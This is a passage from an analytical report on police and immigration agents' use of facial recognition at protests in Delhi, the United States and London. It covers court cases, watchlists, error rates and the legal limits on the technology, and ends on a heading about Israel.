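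Police also said that the system holds only people accused of serious offences. But they told the court that a special investigation team would examine only those of the 2,873 people whose previous cases were serious, according to Madhyamam's *Delhi Police tells SC facial recognition used only to catch ‘criminals’*. That selection would be unnecessary if every record in the system involved a serious offence. The published figures do not show how many of the 2,873 people the police were looking for or how many they arrested.

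The claim that the system captures only the faces of people with records cannot be literally true, because live matching requires making a template of every passing face. The software can then delete the templates that do not match, which may be what police meant when they wrote that it keeps no profiles.

Deleting templates would do little to protect peaceful protesters if police keep the video, because they could run a new search on it at any time. According to Rahim, a senior officer told The Indian Express that police were following no retention rules during the protest and that footage might stay on their systems indefinitely. The Pioneer's *AI cameras help police identify suspects in CJP protest violence* (2026) reports that three days after the march to parliament, police were already using Safe City camera recordings to identify people involved in the clashes, and said that peaceful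 protesters had "nothing to worry about".

On 28 July a lawyer for the protesters told the Supreme Court that police had combined face matches with Aadhaar, the national identity system, and that protesters were receiving messages telling them to come and explain themselves. Police sources had said that the facial recognition system had no access to Aadhaar. On 3 August another lawyer for the protesters said the government had identified all of them through facial recognition. The government's lawyer, Solicitor General Tushar Mehta, replied that "it was not just facial recognition but social media and other things too", according to LiveLaw's *Student Protest Violence* (2026). His answer is hard to reconcile with the claim that police used the software only to find people with records, unless he meant only suspects in the violence.

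### In the courts

Ghosh's petition in the Delhi High Court was mainly about filming. On 17 July the judges declined to hear it urgently. When they took it up on 20 July, Mehta told them, "There is no snooping. There is no surveillance." The week of face matching that police later reported to the Supreme Court began that day.

Mehta argued that police film every protest at Jantar Mantar, as a standing order and earlier court rulings allow. According to Jha's *Right to privacy claims at protest site ironic*, he found it "ironical" that protesters claimed privacy in a place where they and everyone else were making videos. Ghosh's lawyer answered that people can sue a journalist for defamation, but that the state is in a different position. Mehta has a point about the videos, since police can search whatever protesters post, but a stranger who films protesters can't search police files for them.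 India has also joined the treaty that General Comment 37 interprets, and the comment rejects the idea that people give up their privacy by assembling in public.

The High Court asked whether police had written the protest guidelines the Supreme Court had called for in 2018. After the protest ended, the government said the case was moot. On 27 July the judges asked Ghosh to "let things cool down further" and bring a general petition, according to ThePrint's *PIL over surveillance at Jantar Mantar protest infructuous, Centre tells Delhi HC*. They repeated the suggestion the next day. Protests often end before a court rules on how police watched them, so a petition tied to one protest can easily become moot.

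The Supreme Court moved faster, though its main concern at first was police violence. In one order it quashed every criminal case arising from the student protests but let the government proceed against the 2,873 people whom facial recognition software had identified, Civilsdaily reports. On 3 August the judges clarified that an earlier order limiting protection from arrest applied only to protesters facing "heinous" charges, because police were misusing it against students accused of minor offences, according to JURIST's *Supreme Court clarifies student protest order exposing flawed policing of dissent* (2026).

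Rahim's petition directly raises the question of whether facial recognition at protests is legal. On 13 August the judges agreed to hear it together with earlier petitions on the issue. They received the police affidavit on 18 August and had not yet ruled on the question.

India has no law specifically on facial recognition. In 2017 the Supreme Court held that any intrusion on privacy must pass a proportionality test much like the one in human rights law, which first requires a legal basis. In 2025 the home ministry cited to parliament, as that legal basis, a Delhi Police order of 9 June 2022 that permits the technology for identifying "suspected individuals or known criminals". Searching a crowd for known criminals arguably fits those words. But the order came more than two years after the riot investigations began, and Rahim argues that an order the police wrote for themselves is not law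 in the sense the court meant.

He also argues that a 2022 act on identifying suspects does not fill the gap, because it lets police take measurements only from certain groups, such as people who have been arrested or convicted. The data protection act of 2023 gives the state wide exemptions. Police acknowledged that they had not sought a legal opinion before buying the software, and replies to freedom of information requests show that they did no privacy assessment, according to the Internet Freedom Foundation.

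In their affidavit, police called the deployment a proportionate way to keep order and protect life and property, and said existing law allows them to hold the biometric data of people with criminal records. That may justify the database, but it does not settle whether police may scan everyone else to search it. Rahim argues that barricades, entry checks and ordinary video would have served the same purpose. These measures might have kept weapons out, but they would not have identified a wanted man who arrived unarmed.

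Rahim wants the court to stop police from using facial recognition on peaceful assemblies until parliament passes a law allowing it. Failing that, he asks for an assessment of the risks to people's data before each deployment. He also wants police to disclose the database and the match threshold they use, and to let people find out whether the system matched them and have their data deleted. Letting people check for matches would reveal more about false matches than any figure police have released so far.

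Police and the government have continued to expand the system while the case is pending. On 30 September the Union cabinet approved a 17.9 billion rupee traffic scheme that will put 2,500 more AI cameras on Delhi's roads, according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi roads to get 2,500 AI cameras* (2026). In October, *Delhi police riot vans, facial recognition cameras raise surveillance questions* (McConvey, 2026) reported that police were planning AI-equipped riot vans and a network of facial recognition cameras. In November police prepared to use facial recognition at a trade fair.

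## The United States: from the 2020 protests to phone scans by immigration agents

American police and federal agents have used facial recognition on protests in two ways. After the racial justice protests of 2020 and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, investigators searched recorded images for people they suspected of crimes. Since 2025, immigration agents have photographed protesters and observers with their phones, and in some cases searched government databases for their faces on the spot.

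### How Clearview AI built its database

Many of the 2020 searches used Clearview AI, a New York company whose software copies photographs of people from public web pages, including social media, news sites and collections of police photographs. The software makes a template of each face and stores it with the address of the page. An officer uploads a picture and gets back similar faces with links, which often lead to a name, an employer or a circle of friends. The company had about 3 billion images in early 2020. By June 2024 it had more than 50 billion, according to Biometric Update.

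Clearview can identify a first-time protester with no mugshot, even if the only picture of them online is one a friend posted. Deleting the picture later does not delete the company's copy. False matches are also more likely in such a large collection.

### Searching the images of 2020

On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and millions of people joined protests in the following weeks. Most marched peacefully, but some burned buildings, looted shops or attacked officers, and police searched footage to find them.

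Miami police used Clearview to identify a woman they accused of throwing rocks at officers, but wrote in the arrest report only that they had found her through "investigative means". A defendant reading such a report could easily not realize that software had suggested their name. Detectives in Pittsburgh used Pennsylvania's state system. In Washington, an officer found a picture on Twitter of a man accused of assaulting police near the White House and ran it through a system with about 1.4 million photographs that 14 local and federal agencies shared. The public learned of this system only through the man's prosecution.

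In New York, police accused Derrick Ingram, a founder of the protest group Warriors in the Garden, of shouting through a megaphone into an officer's ear at a June march. On 7 August dozens of officers with dogs and a helicopter surrounded his Manhattan flat for about five hours without showing him a warrant. He broadcast the standoff online and turned himself in the next day. Journalists filmed an officer outside the flat holding a report from the police department's Facial Identification Section, with what looked like a photograph from Ingram's Instagram account.

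Police confirmed using facial recognition and said that they compare stills from surveillance video with arrest photographs. That does not explain the Instagram picture, which they may have used as the search image or added after they had a name. Ingram was a public organiser, so officers could probably have identified him without software. The case is better evidence of how readily police used the tool for a minor allegation than of what the tool could do.

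Amnesty International and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, asked the city's police for records of the surveillance of the protests. Police refused, arguing that the search would be too burdensome, and the groups sued in 2021. In 2022, almost two years after the request, a judge ordered the police to hand over about 2,700 documents from March to September 2020.

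For *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 42 agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Twenty reported owning facial recognition systems or using those of other organizations, and six reported using the technology on images of the 2020 unrest and protests. The six were the FBI, the Marshals Service, the Capitol Police, the Park Police, the Postal Inspection Service, and ATF, which handles firearms and explosives, according to Defense One's *20 Federal Agencies Used Face-Recognition Tech in 2019-20* (2021). The postal inspectors used Clearview's facial recognition to investigate stolen mail and damage to postal property, according to Tech Brew (2021).

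All six said they had searched only images of suspected crimes. But the GAO's survey relied on what agencies reported, and 13 of the 14 agencies whose staff used outside systems in criminal investigations did not keep track of which systems they used. One agency told the auditors that its staff used no outside systems, then polled its employees and found that they had run more than 1,000 searches. The only agency that kept track was Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which became the most controversial user of the technology five years later.

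### The Capitol attack

The attack of 6 January 2021 is the best argument for these searches. Supporters of President Trump broke into the Capitol to stop Congress from confirming his election defeat, and about 140 police officers were injured. Police arrested few people that day. But the crowd had filmed itself extensively, and most attackers wore no masks, so the FBI had thousands of clear pictures of people whose names it did not know.

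Clearview's chief executive said that searches rose by 26% the day after the January 6 Capitol riot. Police in Miami and in Oxford, Alabama, ran pictures of rioters through Clearview and sent possible matches to the FBI. The FBI also used a face search tool to find a suspect on his girlfriend's Instagram page, and undercover agents then spoke to him at work to confirm who he was. He had pushed over a barrier that knocked an officer unconscious, and a judge later convicted him.

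It is unclear how much of the investigation depended on such searches. Prosecutors charged nearly 1,600 people over four years. The charging papers cite tips from relatives, colleagues and former partners, the defendants' own posts, and phone location records more often than facial recognition. The FBI received more than 200,000 digital tips in the first weeks. Only three agencies told the GAO that they had run face searches on images of the attack. That probably understates the technology's role, because volunteers calling themselves "Sedition Hunters" also used public face search sites and passed names to the FBI. Facial recognition seems to have started a minority of the cases, and it probably mattered most for people whom nobody they knew had reported.

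In January 2025 Trump, back in office, granted clemency to nearly everyone charged.

### Los Angeles and Chicago in 2025

In June 2025 people in Los Angeles protested against immigration raids. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE and the Border Patrol, filmed them from MQ-9 Predator drones, according to *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a digital rights group. The drones have infrared sensors and can follow scores of people across many miles. DHS posted some of the footage on social media. Video from that height mostly shows where people and cars go, so identifying someone would normally take a closer camera, a phone record or a number plate.

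That September ICE signed a contract with Clearview worth about $3.75 million, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. One stated purpose was to find people who assault officers, which is close to how police used Clearview in 2020. That autumn, agents in Chicago were using a newer tool that works differently.

### What Mobile Fortify does

Mobile Fortify is a facial recognition phone app that ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, began using in May 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maine's *Order on Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) recounts the plaintiffs' allegations that an agent points a phone at someone's face and the app searches about 200 million images in government databases. Bloomberg Government's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) gives a much higher figure for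 the databases behind the app. Both figures may be right if the app searches only part of what DHS holds, or if the larger one counts several pictures of each person.

The central database is the Automated Targeting System, which DHS built to screen travellers and cargo. According to EPIC, it can compare a photograph taken in the street with passport pictures and other travel records. Roughly half of Americans have a passport, so agents can identify many citizens who have never had contact with the police. EPIC (2025) reported that, under a DHS privacy document, people cannot refuse a scan and their data is kept for 15 years, even if they are citizens. The location of the scan is stored with the picture.

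Software that confused two strangers once in a million comparisons would make about 200 false matches in a search of 200 million faces. DHS says it sets a high match threshold, but it has not published error rates for scans in the street. In an Oregon case over arrests without warrants, testimony showed that agents had scanned a detained woman twice and got two different names, both wrong. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes how the app and a mapping tool contributed to such arrests.

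Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that agents may trust a match over a birth certificate. That gives software much more weight than it has in Britain, where the Home Office treats a match only as intelligence.

DHS describes the app as a lawful way to check identity and immigration status. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told Democracy Now! that its use on the street was unprecedented in the country and "blatantly illegal". No court has settled whether this use is legal.

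### Minneapolis

Around December 2025 DHS sent about 2,000 agents to Minneapolis and neighbouring St Paul in what it called Operation Metro Surge. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) cites a city estimate that the operation led to 4,000 arrests. It describes facial recognition as integral to the operation, but does not show how many arrests began with a scan. Residents organised to follow agents' cars, film arrests and warn neighbours. In January federal agents shot dead two people, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, at the scene of such operations, and senior officials called both domestic terrorists.

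A memo told agents sent to the area that month to "capture all images, license plates, identifications, and general information" on protesters and "agitators", and to enter it in one form. The New York Times, in a report carried by Deccan Herald, said it had reviewed two photographs of agents scanning protesters' faces with phones and a video of agents telling people that their faces would go into a database. Agents told at least seven citizens that they were using facial recognition on them, according to local activists cited by Biometric Update. Sahan Journal, a Minnesota news site, published a video in which border agents appear to scan a resident, Nimco Omar.

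The best-known case is that of Nicole Cleland, a 56-year-old volunteer observer, reported in The New York Times' *How ICE already knows who Minneapolis protesters are* (2026). On 10 January she was following an agent's car through her home town, Richfield, when it stopped. The agent walked up, addressed her by name and said that he had "facial recognition" and that his body camera was recording. He accused her of impeding his work and threatened to arrest her if she did it again. Three days later, without giving a reason, DHS cancelled her membership of a programme that speeds travellers through airports. She had belonged since 2014 and says she had had no other contact with law enforcement.

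The agent's remark does not prove that the app supplied her name, because she was sitting in a car and agents can also scan number plates. They do this with an app called Mobile Companion, which returns the owner's name, address and travel patterns. Number plates better explain another common experience in Minnesota, in which agents led observers who were following them to the observers' own homes. Residents called this being "driven home by ICE". For someone on foot with no car nearby, facial recognition is the more likely explanation.

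Illinois and Chicago allege in their own lawsuit that DHS had used such tools more than 100,000 times in the field by January 2026. That figure does not separate protesters from people agents suspected of being in the country illegally.

### Is there a database of protesters?

The clearest remarks about a "domestic terrorist" list come from Maine, where ICE ran a similar operation in January. Colleen Fagan was filming agents outside an apartment complex when two of them photographed her face and number plate. When she asked why, one said, "we have a nice little database", and told her she was now considered a domestic terrorist. Two days earlier, agents in a car park had told Elinor Hilton she was going on a "domestic terrorist watchlist" and that they would come to her house. Both women recorded what the agents said.

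In February Todd Lyons, the acting head of ICE, told Congress that the agency had no database of protesters, the public radio station WYSU (2026) reported. The government's lawyers told the Maine court that the agents had made "empty threats" against DHS policy and that neither woman was in a database. The judge, John Woodcock, noted that the lawyers had carefully avoided saying that no database of protesters existed.

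Other statements from officials suggest the denial was narrow. Two ICE officials told Reuters that the agency was recording protesters' names, photographs, locations and number plates in an internal system. In an April letter to a member of Congress, Lyons wrote that ICE collects biographic and biometric information to identify people its officers engage with, including those they do not arrest, and treats it as an official record. He said these were people who might be obstructing ICE operations. ICE could truthfully deny having a separate list of protesters while keeping records about them in its ordinary investigation files.

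Evidence of such records emerged in October 2026 in *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026), filed by Protect Democracy, which represents the Maine observers. One agent warned an observer, Carlyn Williams, about a terrorism watchlist, then created a record on her in an investigative database. The public version blacks out how he classified her. According to the motion, the record led border officers to detain Williams and her wife. The agent also added other observers to the database for being "professional protestors", and tried but failed to add Hilton.

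The motion is one side's argument, but it cites documents and sworn testimony from the government's own staff. When one team reported that it was leading observers somewhere, the operation's command centre replied, "Take em home." The department's official witness testified that agents who do this are acting within their authority. This evidence does not prove that agents used Mobile Fortify in Maine, and in March the plaintiffs conceded that they did not know whether the agents had run their pictures through any software.

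### Courts, Congress and inspectors

Two rules should have limited this kind of record. The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their free speech rights, unless the records are relevant to an authorised law enforcement activity. A 2023 DHS directive said the department would not use facial recognition to target people solely for exercising their constitutional rights. The directive disappeared from the DHS website in February 2025, and EPIC concludes from this and from the agents' behaviour that DHS rescinded it. DHS told the Maine court that a general policy against profiling people for protected speech still applies.

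The dispute over the Privacy Act depends on what counts as interference. If following an agent's car at a distance impedes an arrest, DHS can classify a record of the driver as law enforcement. Otherwise, the record is the kind of file that Congress banned. Courts in the region that includes Maine have long held that people may film officers in public, unless an officer can reasonably conclude that the filming interferes with the work. Cleland says she left room for other cars between hers and the agents', which would make interference hard to show.

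Judge Woodcock refused an emergency order in March because the plaintiffs had not proved that a database existed or that the agents were following a policy. In the Glukhin case, by contrast, the European judges inferred that police had used facial recognition, partly because Russian law left a protester no way to prove it. Woodcock was ruling at an early stage and allowed the plaintiffs to seek evidence from the government, which led to the October revelations. They have now asked him to bar the threats and the drives to observers' homes, to neutralise Williams's record, and to stop DHS from acting against them on information it collected because they were observing agents. Their request would not stop agents from photographing faces. Both sides had filed papers by mid-October, and Protect Democracy's *Defending Maine communities from federal surveillance and intimidation* (2026) lists no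 decision.

EPIC, Cleland and two other observers went further in a lawsuit filed in California in July, asking a court to strike down the whole practice of recording protesters. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Investigating ICE's Use of Mobile Fortify* describes a separate lawsuit seeking records about the app.

Courts have been reluctant to issue broad orders against DHS. In Minnesota, a judge barred agents from retaliating against peaceful protesters, but an appeals court suspended the order because it protected people beyond those who had sued. In September 2026, a court dismissed an ACLU suit over the use of force and chemical munitions against protesters and observers during Operation Metro Surge (O'Neal, 2026, *ACLU ICE lawsuit over use of force during Operation Metro Surge dismissed*). Journalists in Los Angeles brought the most successful challenge, winning an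 injunction against the use of force in 2025 with nearly 50 detailed witness statements. It is harder to gather that much evidence about facial recognition because people usually cannot tell whether a phone pointed at them is scanning their face.

In Congress, Thompson introduced a bill that would limit the app largely to border crossings, and other Democrats introduced one that would ban ICE and CBP from using facial recognition. Neither bill has become law. In February 2026, the DHS inspector general began an audit of how the department collects, shares and protects biometric data in immigration enforcement.

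### What changed after 2020

| | 2020 protests | Capitol attack | Immigration operations, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the searches targeted | suspects in particular crimes | suspects in particular crimes | people near agents, including peaceful observers |
| Who searched | city police and six federal agencies | federal agencies, with help from local police and volunteers | mainly ICE and the Border Patrol |
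| Images they searched with | recorded footage and social media | recorded footage and social media | photographs from agents' phones |
| Main legal check | a criminal trial, if the defence learned of the search | a criminal trial | a lawsuit by the person scanned |

The most important change is the loss of court review. In 2020, a search was useful to police mainly if it led to a prosecution, in which the defendant had a lawyer and a judge. An observer whom agents scan and release has neither, and may learn of the record only when a border officer stops them or an airport pass stops working. City councils and state legislatures also can't limit federal agents as they can their own police, though police have often found ways around those limits.

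The federal app is now reaching local police as well. ICE planned to give potentially more than a thousand agencies an app that checks immigration status from a face (Cox, 2026, *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*). Some local forces already had access by June (Anderson, 2026, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*), so their officers could carry the app at demonstrations.

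## London: live facial recognition at a march

On 16 May 2026 the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, used live facial recognition as part of a protest operation for the first time. It announced the cameras three days ahead and later published the number of faces scanned and the number of arrests that followed. Delhi's police released a figure for matches but not for faces scanned, so London's figures allow a better check of what live scanning achieves at a demonstration.

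### The cameras at King's Cross

Two large marches took place in central London that Saturday. Unite the Kingdom was an anti-immigration march in the name of Stephen Yaxley-Lennon, a far-right activist better known as Tommy Robinson. The other marked Nakba Day, which commemorates the displacement of Palestinians in 1948. The FA Cup final was on the same day. Police put about 4,000 officers on duty and expected to spend about £4.5 million.

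Deputy Assistant Commissioner James Harman set out the plan in the force's published briefing, *4,000 officers prepare for day of protest in central London*. Police would operate live facial recognition in the borough of Camden, in an area that people going to the Unite the Kingdom march were likely to use, but would not put cameras on the route of either march or at the assembly and rally points. The force's list of deployments, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026*, gives the location as King's Cross, a railway hub about a mile north of Kingsway, where the Unite the Kingdom marchers assembled.

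The force's policy allows police to use cameras for a public event within about 300 metres of it or close to the "nearest operational transport access points", according to the High Court judgment on the policy, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). King's Cross is much more than 300 metres away, so police presumably treated it as the nearest access point. That is a generous reading, because Holborn Underground station, at the top of Kingsway, is closer. But cameras at Holborn would have scanned the assembly point, which police had promised not to do.

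The watchlist held 17,314 people. Under the policy, an event list may include people wanted by the courts, suspects in serious crimes, people with terrorism convictions and people under certain court orders. Attending a lawful protest is not a ground for inclusion. Police Professional's *MPS to deploy facial recognition at protests for first time* (2026) reported that the list would be "intelligence-led", but for an ordinary crime deployment in Croydon the day before, the force had used a list of 17,550 people. Garbett's *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026), a critical report by a Green member of the London Assembly, found that nearly every list was slightly longer than the last. She concluded that police add names to a standing list instead of making a new one each time. A list made for one march would probably be far shorter than 17,000, though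 similar lengths don't prove that the names were the same.

The published results allow a comparison of the march with an ordinary Wednesday at King's Cross station and with the Notting Hill Carnival, a street festival where police have used the cameras for years.

| Occasion in 2026 | Watchlist | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Arrests | Faces scanned per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
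| King's Cross station, 15 April | 17,798 | 26,343 | 8 | 1 | 7 | about 3,800 |
| King's Cross, day of the marches, 16 May | 17,314 | 13,111 | 3 | 0 | 3 | about 4,400 |
| Notting Hill Carnival, four sites, 30–31 August | about 18,700 | about 293,000 | 221 | 1 | 129 | about 2,300 |

The force also recorded zero true alerts for 16 May. This is probably a clerical error, since police arrested three people after three alerts.

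The cameras found wanted people at about the same rate on the day of the march as on the ordinary Wednesday, though three arrests are too few for a firm comparison. The list doesn't record what the three were wanted for or whether they were going to the march. Police said on the day that they had spotted two men arriving for Unite the Kingdom who were wanted over an incident in Birmingham in which a man was run over. Their post, as quoted by LADbible, did not mention facial recognition. The results are good evidence that cameras at a busy station find wanted people, but they do not show that the march attracted more of them or that the arrests prevented violence.

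The match threshold of 0.64 partly explains why there were no false alerts. At 0.6, the error rate the National Physical Laboratory measured for this software implies about four false matches for a watchlist and crowd of this size. According to *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the force's cameras scanned more than three million faces in 2025 and produced 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest.

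### Why one march and not the other

Eight months earlier, the force had chosen not to use live facial recognition at the Unite the Kingdom march of 13 September 2025, which drew more than 110,000 people and where violence injured 26 officers. The commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, said there had been no "intelligence basis" for using it because the organisers' previous protests had passed without significant trouble, according to Biometric Update's *London police face questions after not deploying LFR at far-right rally*. By contrast, he said, police had built up an intelligence case for the carnival over several years. He was more cautious about protests than about other events because of the possible chilling effect, according to Briefly's *Met chief reveals why facial recognition was not used at Tommy Robinson*, but he did not rule out using the cameras where police had intelligence about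 serious violence.

In May 2026 Harman said that police expected a large crowd and had intelligence that some people who might attend were likely to threaten public safety. He also described the attacks on officers in September. This is consistent with Rowley's rule, since the September violence gave police the record of trouble that had been missing. But police did not publish the intelligence, so outsiders cannot judge how specific it was.

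Harman raised the problem that police had still not identified more than 50 suspects from the September march, but the cameras could do little to help. The watchlist consists mainly of custody images, and CCTV stills are not accurate enough to use, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). The software could therefore match a suspect only if police already held a good photograph of them.

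Harman gave no separate reason for not using facial recognition at the Nakba march. He did say that police had made arrests at earlier marches by the same coalition for stirring up racial hatred and supporting terrorist organisations, and had changed the route of 21 of its 33 large marches since October 2023, 17 times to protect Jewish communities. The most likely explanation is that police need intelligence of a threat to public safety before they can use facial recognition at an event. Harman's complaints about the Nakba coalition mainly concerned speech and intimidation, whereas he described physical violence at Unite the Kingdom. That distinction would be defensible, but police should have explained it, because using facial recognition at only one of two opposed marches invites accusations of bias.

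Detectives used retrospective facial recognition on both marches, searching police databases for faces in footage of the protests, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met releases 14 images as 16 May protest investigations continue*. They were investigating threats to kill, but also chants and placards, including references to "intifada" and anti-Muslim slogans. When the software found no match, they asked the public for help. Police could therefore run a face search on someone at the Nakba march over something they had shouted, even if that person had never been near King's Cross.

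### The Cardiff protest and the Bridges ruling

Harman said it was the first time "we" would use live facial recognition in a protest operation, which is accurate for his force. Reuters and Statewatch's *England* (2026) reported it as the first use at any protest, but South Wales Police had used the technology from a van in March 2018 outside an arms fair in Cardiff, where Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was protesting peacefully. Bridges believed that police had also scanned him on a shopping street three months earlier. He sued, lost in the High Court in 2019 and won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020.

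The appeal judges found three faults with what South Wales Police had done:

- **Too much discretion.** The force's documents did not make clear who could be on a watchlist, and one category covered "other persons where intelligence is required". They contained no criteria for where cameras could go. Individual officers therefore had too much freedom to decide, and the interference with private life was not "in accordance with the law", as Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires.
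- **A flawed data protection assessment.** The law required the force to assess the risks to people's rights before processing their data. It had wrongly assumed that its use of the technology did not infringe Article 8, so it did not deal properly with those risks.
- **An incomplete check for bias.** Public bodies must consider how their actions affect different groups. The force had never satisfied itself, directly or through independent testing, that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. The judges did not find that the software was biased.

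Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges considered the impact on each person scanned but not matched negligible, and said it did not become weightier because many others were scanned too. This is the most direct judicial answer to the complaint that live scanning treats a whole crowd as suspects. It is open to doubt because, if each person's loss is tiny but real, scanning three million people must do more harm than scanning one, and the proportionality test is supposed to weigh total harms against total benefits. In *Glukhin v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights later described the technology as highly intrusive. Bridges's grounds of appeal did not concern freedom of assembly, so the Court of Appeal did not weigh the effect on people who might stay away from a protest.

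The duty to check for bias still matters in London. Eight of the ten false alerts in the force's 2025 annual report involved Black people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. But chance alone is unlikely to explain it. If three in ten people scanned were Black, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve Black people only about once in 600 such samples. The force may have tested something different, or a few people may have triggered several alerts each, as happened in the Corsight trial.

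### The High Court challenge of 2026

In February 2024 the Metropolitan Police's cameras wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson and made him prove his identity. When he declined to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. He sued together with Silkie Carlo, director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, who often attends protests and feared the cameras' effect on them. The force published a new policy in September 2024 and paid Thompson a settlement over the old one. He and Carlo then challenged the new policy.

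On 21 April 2026 the High Court dismissed the claim. The claimants had argued that the policy gave officers too much choice over whom to look for and where, particularly in "crime hotspots". The judges held that the policy resolved the questions left open in Bridges. The policy allows live facial recognition only at hotspots, in protective operations that include public events, and where police have specific intelligence about a person's whereabouts. It also lists who may be on each kind of watchlist.

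Rowley went further than the ruling when he said the court had been clear that the force's use of the technology was lawful. According to the High Court's summary of the judgment, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the claimants did not challenge the proportionality of the policy or deployments at major public events. The judges therefore did not decide whether scanning people on their way to a march is ever necessary. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, adds that the judges did not consider whether the offences on the list justified the technology, and reports that Thompson intended to appeal.

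The judges did give weight to a safeguard requiring a senior officer to consider, before each deployment, whether the cameras may deter people from taking part in a lawful assembly. The officer must refuse permission if a less intrusive method would achieve the aim, or if the harm to rights outweighs the benefit. A court would ask similar questions, but here a police officer answers them. The published results for 16 May do not include the officer's answers.

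### Does everyone pass an identity check?

Two days before the march, Big Brother Watch (2026) said that a biometric identity check "cannot become a prerequisite for free speech". The cameras checked whether each passer-by resembled anyone on the watchlist and discarded the templates of those who did not, so most people were not identified. The live picture blurs the faces of people without a match, and police must normally delete the video within 31 days. An officer who checked every marcher's identity documents would learn far more. People could also join the march without passing the cameras by arriving through another station.

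The objection is stronger if it concerns trust. People who pass the cameras cannot see the list or verify the deletion, and the force wrote the policy that governs both and can change it. In Moscow, police used a similar system to stop people they had listed for taking part in rallies. London's policy has no such category, and London's police publish far more than Moscow's. But Parliament has never set the limits, so marchers have to rely on the police to follow their own rules.

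The police also have a stronger case for using live facial recognition in general than for using it at this march. Reuters reported about 2,500 arrests with the technology since the start of 2024, and the force says that more than 100 of those arrested were sex offenders. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads this work for the force, cited a convicted paedophile whom the cameras picked out while he was walking hand in hand with an eight-year-old girl. Preventing such harm is a serious benefit, but stops without an arrest are common. Garbett counted 1,130 arrests in 2025 and 925 people whom officers stopped but took no further action against.

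Police can catch wanted people at King's Cross on any day of the year, so scanning people on their way to a protest needs the further justification of preventing violence there. The policy also lets police use the cameras to deter dangerous people from attending, but the figures would not show whether any stayed away on 16 May. The announcement reached peaceful people too, and nobody has published evidence of how either group reacted.

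Judging by what police have published, the King's Cross deployment did little harm, but the case that it was necessary is weak. Placing the cameras away from the march made them less intrusive but also meant that they probably captured only a small part of the crowd. A short watchlist of people with a record of violence at such events, or under court orders to stay away, would have answered much of the objection and fitted the stated purpose better. The force does not seem to have made scanning at protests routine. Its list of deployments up to 16 October includes no other event deployment at a protest, and the event deployments it names or dates after May were at the carnival and football matches.

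### Face coverings

Marchers who distrust the cameras may want to cover their faces, but on 16 May police could also order people to uncover theirs. Under section 60AA of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994, a senior officer can authorise such orders in a particular area for a limited time. Officers there may require people to remove anything they appear to be wearing mainly to hide their identity, and refusing is an offence. LADbible reported that police arrested a woman at the Palestine march who appeared to have refused to remove her mask.

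The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, went further by proposing an offence of concealing one's identity at a protest in an area that police have designated, with defences for health, religion and work. The offence is narrower than Hong Kong's 2019 ban, which applied to all public gatherings of the kinds it covered. But it conflicts with the UN Human Rights Committee's view that a face covering does not in itself indicate violent intent.

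The live cameras on 16 May were away from both marches, so an order to unmask on the route did not expose anyone to live matching, but it could give detectives a clearer face to search for afterwards.

### Vans, lampposts and a statute

Police use of live facial recognition is growing faster than the law on it. The government paid for ten camera vans for seven forces, then announced 40 more in January 2026. That is enough for every force in England and Wales to have one, according to Statewatch. In Croydon, the Metropolitan Police mounted cameras on lampposts and other fixed structures instead of vans. The force made 173 arrests in 24 operations there between October 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), a digest of press reports, says that permanent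 cameras will start scanning shoppers on Oxford Street in December. By late November, 100 officers in London were trialling handheld facial recognition, according to Big Brother Watch.

Fixed cameras could change how police decide whether to use facial recognition at protests, because a march may pass cameras already mounted on lampposts, whereas a van has to be sent. The force's policy gives the example of a demonstration that passes through a crime hotspot, under which officers should also consider the chilling effect. The High Court refused to consider permanent cameras, calling the question speculation.

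The government plans to set rules for police use of facial recognition in a Police Reform Bill. In the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for new laws, it promised rules on when police can justify using the technology and a single regulator to oversee it. On 4 November the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, the civil liberties group Liberty had asked for a law modelled on the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter limits on the most intrusive uses. The government's biometrics commissioner supports the plan but wants Parliament to define the safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

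For protesters, the most important detail will be whether the law limits live scanning at demonstrations or leaves that decision to a senior police officer, as the current policy does. The Oxford Street cameras are due to start before Parliament decides.

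## Israel and the West Bank: face scans, remote-controlled launchers and tear-gas drones

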